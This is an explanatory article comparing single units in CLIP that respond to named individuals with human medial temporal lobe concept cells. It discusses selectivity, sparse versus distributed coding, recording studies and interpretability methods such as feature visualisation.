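# Single neurons that respond to named individuals in vision-language models, and what they show about how concepts are stored

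## Units, selectivity, and the ways a network can store a concept

A person neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds most strongly to one individual and to things associated with that individual. The best-known examples come from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the half of CLIP that processes images and found units for several public figures and fictional characters. These units respond to photographs and drawings of a person and to pictures of the written name. One responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had reported cells in the human brain that similarly responded to a single celebrity in all these forms.

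The finding bears on the old question of whether brains and artificial networks store the concept of a person in a dedicated unit or only as a pattern across many units. A unit that responds to one person is weaker evidence for the first possibility than it seems, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### Units, activations and layers

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The weights are learned in training and then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer has three units with activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 then has the sum 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666.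 The function in the example is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has the sum −3.018, so its activation is 0.

Researchers also call a unit a "neuron", but that word can mean two things in convolutional networks, a common design for images. A unit in these networks applies one filter at every position in the picture, so its output is a map of numbers. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call this map a channel and use "neuron" for one position in it. Work on CLIP mostly treats the whole map as the neuron, so researchers must summarize the map, for example by averaging it, to get a single activation per picture.

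### Selectivity and invariance

Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one thing than to others. Invariance is how consistently it responds to the same thing when that thing's appearance or form changes. A unit can have either without the other. The table gives made-up activations of three units for four people. Each cell lists the responses to a photograph, a drawing and the written name, in that order.

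| Person | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9, 8, 7 | 9, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 6 |
| Ben | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 7, 7 |
| Clara | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 6 |
| David | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 7, 6 |

Unit B is selective for Anna but not invariant, and may respond only to her haircut. Unit C responds to people in general, in any form, so it is invariant but not selective. Only unit A resembles the units in CLIP. It also responds a little to David, which is realistic if David is, say, Anna's business partner. Goh and colleagues found a Barack Obama unit that also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama. Their comparison unit from InceptionV1, an older image network, is neither selective nor invariant, since it responds to faces of people in general and hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

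Researchers often compress selectivity into one number. A common index, which *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* (2024) applies to model neurons, takes a unit's activations r to N stimuli and computes

s = (1 − (Σr)² / (N · Σr²)) / (1 − 1/N).

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to a single stimulus. Over the twelve stimuli in the table, unit C scores 0.01, unit A, which responds to Anna in every form, scores 0.60, and unit B, the photograph-only unit, scores 0.98. Part of the gap between A and B comes from the weak response to David, but most of it arises because the index counts Anna's photograph, drawing and name as three unrelated stimuli. A high score over many images is therefore poor evidence by itself that a unit has anything to do with a concept.

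### Local, sparse and dense codes

A unit's response to Anna doesn't show how the rest of the network represents her. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local codes, in which each concept has its own unit, from distributed codes, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. In a dense distributed code, about half the units are active at once. In a sparse one, each concept activates only a small share of the units, and each unit helps represent a few concepts.

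Suppose that units are either on or off, and that a network has to tell eight people apart. A local code needs eight units. A dense code needs only three, because three on/off units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, from 000 to 111. A sparse code with exactly two of five units on at a time has (5 × 4)/2 = 10 patterns, enough for ten people, although two in five is not very sparse. N units can represent N people in a local code and 2 to the power N in a dense one, so the gap widens quickly as N grows.

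If one unit fails and stays off, the local code loses one person and the other seven are unaffected. In the three-unit code, the failure affects everyone. If the first unit is dead, 101 becomes 001, which already represents someone else, and the eight people collapse into four indistinguishable pairs. In the five-unit code, each unit is part of four people's patterns, so six of the ten people are unaffected and the other four have one active unit instead of two. If unit 1 fails, the person who used to activate units 1 and 2 activates only unit 2. A later layer that had adjusted to the loss could still identify her, since nobody else activates unit 2 alone. Without that adjustment, her new pattern is as close to the patterns of the three other people who use unit 2 as it is to her old one.

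The three-unit code is this fragile because it uses every available pattern. Large dense codes leave many patterns unused, and Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, accordingly rates their fault tolerance as very high and that of local codes as nil. Hinton and colleagues showed the effect in a small simulation. Their network linked 20 written words to 20 meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words. After long training, it gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit usually caused slightly more errors on several words rather than the loss of one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

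The codes also differ in how selective a single unit appears when an observer records from it. The unit responds to one person in eight in the local code, four in eight in the three-unit code, and four in ten in the five-unit code. An observer would not mistake a unit in either of the last two codes for one individual's neuron, but the mistake is easy to make in a larger sparse code. For example, a code with 1,000 units, of which 10 are active for each person, allows about 2.6 × 10²³ patterns. If the network uses its units evenly, each one is active for 1% of people, or about 100 people if the network can recognise 10,000. An observer who tests a unit with 100 of these people, chosen at random, will find, on average, one who activates it. The observer might naturally conclude that the unit represents only that person, when it also responds to about 99 others.

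Földiák raises the same difficulty for recordings from brains. A cell that responds to very few of the stimuli in a test may respond to others that nobody tried, so the recording cannot establish extremely narrow tuning. He also describes an opposite bias. Experimenters have limited time and move on from cells whose preferred stimulus they cannot find, so they are most likely to miss the most selective cells. Such recordings therefore cannot settle whether there are "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to only one concept and are the only neuron to represent it.

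It also matters what the people who share a unit have in common. A code's patterns may be assigned at random, or its units may stand for properties such as being a politician or an athlete. Földiák considers this distinction more important than sparseness. With meaningful units, similar people get overlapping patterns, and what a network learns about one of them carries over to the others. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions becomes more likely to associate gorillas with onions, with no further training. Learning doesn't carry over this way in a local code unless the designer adds a mechanism for it, but a local code is better at representing two people at once, whereas in the three-unit code, 001 and 010 combine to make 011, the pattern for a third person who is not there.

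These categories are less tidy than the toy examples suggest. Spratling (2005) argued in *Local versus distributed* that the terms "local" and "distributed" are open to misinterpretation and describe neural coding poorly. Hinton and colleagues had conceded that the two are hard to separate, because if a unit for Anna passes some activation to units for people like her, many units end up active, much as in a distributed code. A further complication in networks with graded activations is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

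### What CLIP learns from captions

The name CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts from the internet. It has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The image encoder is either a convolutional network of the ResNet type or a vision transformer. The text encoder is a transformer, the design that language models use. A further matrix of learned weights maps the output of each encoder into a shared space, where a picture vector u and a caption vector v have the same number of entries. Their similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

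s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Training proceeds in batches of N pairs, and Radford and colleagues used a very large N of 32,768. The model computes the score of every picture with every caption in the batch, N × N scores in all. For picture i the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where s_ii is the score with the picture's own caption, j runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a learned "temperature" that sets how much a difference in score counts. The same calculation runs from each caption over all the pictures, and the full loss averages the two directions. Suppose a picture scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with two others. At τ = 0.07, the starting value in training, the fraction in brackets is about 0.77 and the loss about 0.26. The loss falls when the true pair moves closer together or the false pairs move apart.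 This is what makes it a "contrastive" loss. CLIP never has to produce the words of a caption, only to tell the right caption from the wrong ones.

Although this loss does not refer to people, it rewards an image encoder for recognising individuals when that helps rule out wrong captions. Several pictures in a batch of 32,768 may well show a man in a suit at a microphone, each with a caption that names a different politician. An encoder that registered only those shared features could not match the pictures to their captions, and its loss would be higher than necessary. Goh and colleagues similarly argue that people need to know who is speaking to caption a picture of a politician or celebrity, and that such pictures are among the most popular on the internet. The way Radford and colleagues collected their data probably added to the pressure to recognise individuals. They searched for texts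 that contained any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each query. The queries included the names of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, which must include many famous people. Training an image classifier on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset creates no comparable pressure to tell one politician from another.

The training loss applies only to the final vectors. Pictures of Anna have to end up near captions that name her, and a single unit for Anna or a pattern over hundreds of units could achieve this equally well. When OpenAI announced the person neurons, it gave an example of recognition without a dedicated unit. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron despite their best efforts.

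The units that Goh and colleagues studied lie in the image encoder, just before the step into the shared space. They approximate the rest of the calculation as

score = (xᵀ W t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

where x lists the activations of the units in that layer, t is the text vector and W is a matrix of weights. For a given caption, W t assigns a weight to every unit, and the top of the fraction is the sum of each activation times its weight. A unit for Anna can therefore raise the score of captions that name her, provided that its weight for those captions is positive. The formula ignores where things are in the picture, and Goh and colleagues admit that it is a somewhat extreme simplification.

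A written name can enter CLIP as a caption, through the text encoder, or as letters inside a picture, through the image encoder. When Goh and colleagues report that a unit responds to text, they mean letters inside a picture. They find agreement between a face and a caption less interesting because it is an expected result of the training objective.

### Three questions about each unit

Three questions apply to any unit that researchers have named after a person: how selective it is, whether it responds to that person in different forms, and whether the network depends on it.

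A good test of selectivity uses many people, especially people who look like the supposed subject or are connected with them. A test with a hundred randomly chosen faces cannot distinguish a unit that responds only to Anna from one that also responds to 99 strangers, because those strangers are unlikely to be in the sample. Testing whether a unit responds to a person in different forms requires photographs, drawings and the written name of that person. It also requires other people's names as a control, since the unit might respond to any text.

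A unit can respond to Anna in every form even if later layers don't use its activation. To test whether the network depends on the unit, researchers switch it off, a procedure called ablation, and look for what the network can no longer do. Feucht and Bau describe a scene-classification network in which switching off one unit for snow lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%, so that network clearly used the unit. An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may store Anna as a pattern over many units or may have a second unit for her. A local code can reserve a small set of neurons for a concept instead of just one, as Földiák and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding*.

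## Neurons in the human brain that respond to one celebrity

The celebrity cells that OpenAI compared with its CLIP units lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is key to forming memories of facts and events. Researchers can record single cells there because of epilepsy surgery. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) reports that drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of epilepsy patients. Surgeons can help some of these patients by removing the tissue where the seizures start. If they cannot locate that tissue from outside the brain, they insert depth electrodes and wait for seizures, which can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Thin wires at the tip of each electrode also pick up the spikes, or electrical pulses, of individual cells. While they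 wait, patients can look at pictures on a laptop.

One wire picks up several cells at once, so software sorts the spikes by shape into groups called "units". A single unit contains spikes from one cell, whereas a multi-unit mixes spikes from several cells that the software could not separate. Without this sorting, researchers easily miss the most selective cells. On one wire, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. Only 1% of them came from a cell that responded to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and that cell's response was invisible in the unsorted recording.

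### The Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry cells

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients. In a screening session, they showed the patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it showed a human face. The researchers then identified the pictures that had made any unit respond. In a later test session, they showed three to eight different views of each person, landmark, animal or object in those pictures, about 89 pictures in all.

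A unit counted as responsive to a picture if its median number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the unit's average before the pictures by five standard deviations. Of 993 units in 21 test sessions, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these units responded to only 2.8% of the pictures they were tested with.

The researchers then tested whether each responsive unit responded to a person or just to a particular photograph. For each unit, they lowered a threshold on the number of spikes step by step, plotting the share of the person's pictures above the threshold against the share of all other pictures above it. The area under the curve is 1 if every picture of the person evokes more spikes than every other picture, and about 0.5 if the person makes no difference. They repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of pictures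 and called a unit invariant if its area was larger than all 99. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 were invariant: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for food.

The Jennifer Aniston cell, in the left posterior hippocampus of one patient, had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. The patient saw 87 pictures, and the cell fired at all seven that showed Aniston alone, with an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Before the pictures appeared, it averaged only 0.02 spikes per 700 milliseconds. It responded weakly or not at all to other people, famous or not, and it did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. This is odd if the cell represents Aniston, because she was just as visible in those pictures.

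The Halle Berry cell, in another patient's right anterior hippocampus, is better evidence for a concept because it responded to more varied forms. It fired at photographs of the actress, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the letters "Halle Berry", which have no visual features in common with her face. It did not respond to other drawings or to pictures of someone else as Catwoman, so the result can't be explained by line drawings in general or by the costume.

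In a third case, a multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The response followed what the patient believed the picture showed. *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2014) tested this more directly, using pictures that blended the faces of two people the patient knew. The researchers biased the patients' perception so that the same blend could look like either person. The neurons' firing closely followed which person the patient reported seeing.

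In the 2005 study, the researchers tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a subject and its name but not to other names. For most of the 51 invariant units, the evidence therefore shows only invariance across pictures.

### Written and spoken names

Four years later, Quian Quiroga and colleagues added sound in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). They recorded more than 750 neurons in seven patients, according to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*. The patients saw three pictures of each subject, read its name and heard a computer say it. One cell, in the left anterior hippocampus, responded to Oprah Winfrey in all these forms and, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, responded to pictures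 of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to no other picture, text or sound.

Five neurons responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had not met before the study. One of them fired 300 times more strongly for Quian Quiroga. The brain can evidently produce such a response within a day or two, so a cell can become selective for one person without years of seeing that person on television.

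Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, found that most of these neurons respond in an almost binary way. The researchers could tell from the response that the patient was looking at a certain person, but not which picture of that person it was. The effect also extends to smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word.

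Researchers now call neurons of this kind concept cells. The press often used an older name, "grandmother cells", which the discoverers reject.

### Where the grandmother cell came from

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, and argued that later cells combine the outputs of earlier ones into more complex features. In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extrapolated from this hierarchy and proposed that it ends in "gnostic" units that each respond to one familiar face or object. The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin used a similar idea in a story he told students at MIT in 1969. In the story, a fictitious Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, erases the concept of "mother" from a patient's brain by removing all of the several thousand neurons that represent it, and then moves on to the concept of "grandmother".

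Neither of them claimed that each concept has only one cell, so the familiar objection that a person would forget her grandmother if one neuron died doesn't apply to their views. The recordings also practically rule out a single Aniston cell, because the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons and the chance that a wire would land next to the only one is negligible. Whether each of the many Aniston cells responds only to her is still an open question.

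In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that each cell responds to only one person or object. Some units responded to more than one. The sessions were short, so many stimuli went untested, which is the problem Földiák described. The researchers also found effective pictures so quickly that each cell probably responded to other people or objects too.

Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two subjects, but six of those eight were multi-units, which could have contained two cells that each responded to one subject. That leaves only two of the 30 single units as clear cases of a cell responding to two subjects. The fact that other stimuli were not tested is not evidence that a cell responds to more subjects.

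*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the Aniston cell later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Another cell responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*, and a third to both snakes and spiders. Four weeks before Prince William and Kate Middleton's wedding, Rey and colleagues recorded a unit that responded to each of them and to the two together.

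The subjects that activate the same cell are usually related, much as the Barack Obama unit in CLIP also responds to Michelle Obama. Defenders of grandmother cells can say that such a cell represents one broader concept, such as the blonde women in *Friends*, but no recording could refute their hypothesis if any pair of subjects that activates a cell counts as one concept.

### How many concepts does one cell respond to?

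If a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them, a picture of one of these subjects has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a given cell. A typical session had about 42 units and 88 pictures, so the researchers should have found 42 × 88/10,000 ≈ 0.4 responsive units per session. They found 7.9, about 20 times as many. They had chosen many of the pictures because the same subjects had triggered responses in screening, but screening used only about 94 pictures, so this choice would hardly raise the expected number.

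Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate of sparseness, a, which they define as the share of all known subjects to which a cell responds. They began by treating every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a cell then responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

f(a) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)ˢ′, with s′ = S − s,

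where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the curve peaks at 1%. For a cell that responds to none, the average of the curve is still about 1%, even though the true value may be far lower. One cell is therefore not very informative. Waydo and colleagues instead combined all the cells in a session, using the number of cells that responded to anything and the number of pictures that made at least one cell respond.

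Their data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. With the threshold of five standard deviations, the average estimate of a was 0.54% and the most likely value was 0.23%. With a threshold of three, they were 1.2% and 0.70%, so the apparent sparseness depends partly on how strong a response must be to count. Waydo and colleagues concluded that a is most likely between 0.2% and 1%. At 0.54%, a typical picture activates about 5 million of the billion neurons. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them.

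The model fits the recordings only in part. With a sparseness of 0.54%, it predicts 15.9 responsive units in a typical session, twice the 7.9 observed, but it comes close on the number of pictures that triggered a response (17.9 predicted, 16.4 observed). Responses were therefore concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts. Cells may differ widely in how many subjects they respond to, or some sessions may have included several pictures of the same person, which the model treats as independent. A cruder calculation that uses only the 7.9 responsive units out of 42 gives a sparseness of about 0.24%, or 24 subjects out of 10,000.

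In the 2005 data, 64 of 343 single units (19%) responded to something, compared with 68 of 650 multi-units (10%). These figures don't support one defense of the idea that each cell has only one subject, which is that multi-units inflate the count because a cluster of several cells has several chances to respond.

Another defence is that the pictures were not a random sample. The researchers picked celebrities and places that the patients knew, along with their relatives. *Human medial temporal lobe neurons respond preferentially to personally relevant images* (Viskontas, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2009) reports the effect its title describes, so familiar subjects probably do have more cells. But the difference would have to be very large. If 88 pictures account for 19% of the cells and the other 9,912 subjects share the remaining 81%, a tested subject must have, on average, about 26 times as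 many cells as an untested one.

Silent cells are a more serious problem. Electrodes detect only cells that fire, and a cell with one subject stays silent unless that subject appears. Waydo and colleagues cite evidence that up to two in three cells in the rat hippocampus may be silent while the animal behaves normally. If the same holds for the patients, the share of responsive cells falls from 19% to about 6%, still well above 1%. But they also cite an estimate that 120 to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode in the hippocampus, of which researchers typically identify one to five. Even five out of 120 is only one cell in 24, which would reduce the responsive share to about 0.8%, roughly what we would expect if each cell had one subject. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. Cells that have responded to two subjects, such as Aniston and Kudrow,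 are stronger evidence against grandmother cells than the sampling argument.

They also mention the possibility that the cells signal which things are recent or familiar rather than what they are. Each cell might then respond to one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of subjects the memory system is currently tracking, instead of dozens out of tens of thousands. Millions of neurons would still respond to a typical picture.

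In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), Quian Quiroga and his co-workers granted that grandmother cells could in principle produce such selective and abstract responses, but they considered this extreme interpretation unlikely. Quian Quiroga later estimated that about a million neurons or fewer represent a given concept. He considered even this estimate high, because the pictures usually showed things that were very familiar to the patients.

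### The localist reply

Supporters of local codes draw the opposite conclusion from the same recordings. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that grandmother cells are biologically plausible and that the brain uses them. Roy made a broader case in *A theory of the brain* (2012), which also cites place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), he argued that the Oprah Winfrey and Saddam Hussein cells each encode the concept itself and not some visual feature, because they respond to the person's picture, written name and spoken name.

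Part of this dispute is about words. Roy's evidence includes a neuron that fired at both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that fired at a spider and a snake, so his localist cells need not be exclusive to one thing. The discoverers agree that a few cells carry a great deal of information. In 2005 they called the code "explicit", meaning that an observer could in principle tell from very few neurons that a particular person was present. The two sides disagree in substance about how many unrelated subjects a typical cell responds to, and Bowers's appeal to plausibility does not settle that. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the grandmother-cell idea, likewise objects that mere possibility is too weak a reason to accept something.

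Studies of whole populations of neurons find less localized coding. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons in 24 patients with a model that decoded five categories of picture, and found that the neurons encoded these categories in a distributed way. This result is compatible with concept cells, because the study concerned categories rather than individuals, and a decoder can add up many neurons' weak signals, which a threshold of five standard deviations would discard.

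### Comparison, recall and sleep

In most of these experiments, patients did little more than look at one picture at a time. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, had 12 patients compare pictures. The patient read a question such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?", saw two pictures in turn and chose between them. Each experiment used only four pictures, which the researchers had selected because they evoked responses. Of 2,512 neurons, 128 responded to exactly one of the four pictures. Of these, 61 also responded more strongly to questions that named the subject of that picture, and the researchers classed them as concept neurons.

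One of these neurons responded to a picture of a tie. When a strawberry followed the tie and the patient had to compare them, the neuron fired again while the strawberry was on the screen. It did not respond to the strawberry, even after the tie, in two control tasks where the patient either counted red crosses between the pictures or compared each picture with a third thing named in the question. Of the 61 concept neurons, 33 responded to other pictures when the task required a comparison with their preferred subject. These responses came about 400 milliseconds later than the response to the preferred picture, and the neurons as a group did not show them reliably when the patient only had to judge which picture was brighter.

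A neuron can therefore respond to a thought that a picture prompts rather than to what the picture shows. A neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston could fire at a picture of Lisa Kudrow because the picture makes the patient think of Aniston, or because the neuron represents both women. Timing might help distinguish these explanations, since a neuron that represents both women should respond equally quickly to either, whereas a response that depends on thinking of Aniston should come later.

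In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) followed such cells through a night. In the morning, 17 patients saw 100 to 150 pictures, and the researchers built a simple story for each patient from up to 12 pictures that had evoked responses. In the evening, they tested the cells again with these pictures and with the written names. The patients then learned the story and recalled its contents in order six times, and again the next morning.

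The researchers tracked 1,415 units, of which 339 responded to at least one picture. They excluded 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 selective units, and 86 of these also responded to the written name. The share of selective units that also responded to the name was highest in the amygdala (40 of 93) and the hippocampus (31 of 98) and much lower in the parahippocampal cortex (15 of 123), a neighbouring region. Because of the exclusion, we can infer little from the count of 314 about how many other subjects each unit might respond to. Niediek and colleagues point out that any of the unresponsive units might have turned out to be a concept cell if the set had included the right subject.

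The share of picture-selective units that also respond to a name varies greatly between studies:

| Study | Patients | Units recorded | Units responsive to pictures | Of these, also responsive to the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | 8 | 993 | 132 | 8 (6%) |
| Bausch and colleagues | 12 | 2,512 | 128 | 61 (48%) |
| Niediek and colleagues | 17 | 1,415 | 314 | 86 (27%) |

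The differences probably come more from the methods than from the brains. Bausch and colleagues put the name in a question that the patient had to answer, so the patient had to think about the subject. They then looked for a stronger response than to questions without the name. In the 2005 study, the names were only shown on the screen among the other items, and three of the 21 sessions included no names.

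During recall, the cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when the patient was trying to remember the cells' preferred subject than when trying to remember another part of the story. Niediek and colleagues measured this in the five seconds before the picture appeared as feedback, so nothing on the screen could have caused it. A concept cell can therefore respond to a person the patient is only thinking about.

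Researchers cannot switch off a patient's Aniston cells as they can switch off a unit in CLIP, so it is harder to establish whether the patient needs them. Studying people with brain damage is a rough substitute. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. However, these patients have trouble forming new long-term memories. The cells may therefore matter less for recognising Aniston than for remembering new events that involve her, and the brain may store most of its knowledge of her elsewhere.

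The sleep recordings fit this role in memory. During slow-wave sleep after learning, the neurons for the story's subjects became active again. They tended to fire together, particularly during ripples (brief, fast oscillations in the hippocampus), and at intervals short enough to change the connections between them. But they did not fire in the order of the story, whereas place cells in rodents can fire during sleep in sequences that correspond to the animal's path. Niediek and colleagues attribute the difference to when the cells acquire their tuning. A place cell can acquire its preferred location while the animal explores a new environment, but the concept cells already responded to their subjects, and to the written names, before the patients read the story.

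## How researchers find out what a unit responds to

Researchers have much better access to CLIP than to a patient's brain. They can record every unit in a layer, test it with millions of pictures and switch it off. This makes highly selective units easy to find, but it can still be hard to tell what they are selective for. In their first survey of CLIP, Goh and colleagues looked at the pictures that activate each unit most, at synthetic images optimised to activate it, and at the English words that activate it most when they appear in a picture. They then studied a few units more closely by labelling pictures from across each unit's full range of activations.

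### Top-activating pictures

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the top ones. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man unit this way, according to the contribution notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

Ranking pictures by how strongly they activate a unit can mislead, because some things often appear together in pictures. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at a certain angle. Many of the pictures that activate it most show clocks, so someone who looked only at the top-ranked pictures might think it responds to clocks. Similarly, a unit that responds to flags could be mistaken for one that responds to a politician who usually appears in front of them.

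One remedy is to calculate how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to the activation. Each contribution is one product in the weighted sum. In the small example from Feucht and Bau in the first section, the third unit contributes 0.606 of the 0.666 total. Cammarata and colleagues made this calculation for the curve unit and concluded that the curves in the pictures caused its activation. But the calculation goes back only one layer, and the researcher then has to interpret the units in that layer too.

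A ranking also covers only the strongest responses. The curve unit is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. If it also responded weakly to something unrelated to curves, the top-ranked pictures would not show it.

### Feature visualisation

Instead of searching for a picture that activates a unit, researchers can make one. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the activation. If a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, each step is

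x ← x + η ∇a(x).

The gradient ∇a(x) gives the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel value, and η sets the step size. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argued that optimising an image to activate a unit separates the causes of the unit's response from things that merely accompany them. If only the curve of a clock's rim activates the unit, the gradient does not push the image towards including the hands.

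Plain gradient ascent mostly produces noise, with fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints, called regularisers. Some penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, which suppresses noise but also discourages genuine edges. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. A third approach uses a generative model to confine the search to realistic images. Its results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the generative model.

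For most of their images, Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. They described each image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which also reduces noise. At each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

A single optimised image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues therefore optimised several images together and penalised similarity between them. For one unit, the single image looked like the top of a dog's head, but the diverse images suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The dataset pictures that activated it most strongly included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit's images showed cats, foxes and cars.

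Person neurons make this problem worse, since a face, a costume and a written name have little in common visually. Goh and colleagues developed a "faceted" version that steers the image towards a theme such as faces or text. They first collect pictures of the theme and train a linear classifier to distinguish them from other pictures by their activations in an earlier layer of CLIP. They then maximise

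f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, and f is the calculation from that layer to the unit, so f(g(x)) is the unit's activation. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) lists how quickly that activation rises as each entry of g(x) increases. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and wᵀ multiplies the results by the classifier's weights w and adds them up.

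Suppose the earlier layer has three units, for eyes, strokes of letters and sky, with activations (2, 3, 4). Anna's unit responds equally to eyes and letters but not to sky, so the gradient is (1, 1, 0) and the product is (2, 3, 0). If the classifier for faces has weights (1, −1, 0.5), the second term is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. Optimisation can increase it by adding eyes or removing letters. The simpler term wᵀg(x) would be 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and adding sky would also increase it, even though sky has nothing to do with Anna. Goh and colleagues found that including the gradient gives far better images, and they believe this is because it filters out such irrelevant activations.

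Since the researcher chooses the theme, a face in the result is not strong evidence that the unit responds more to faces than to text. The method also worked poorly on the largest CLIP model, and Goh and colleagues could not explain why. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) proposes a technique for large networks that doesn't need a generative model.

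### Do synthetic images help people predict activations?

If synthetic images or dataset photographs explain a unit, people who study them should be able to predict what activates it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, in two experiments with 10 and 23 participants. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs from the dataset. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and experts did no better than laypeople.

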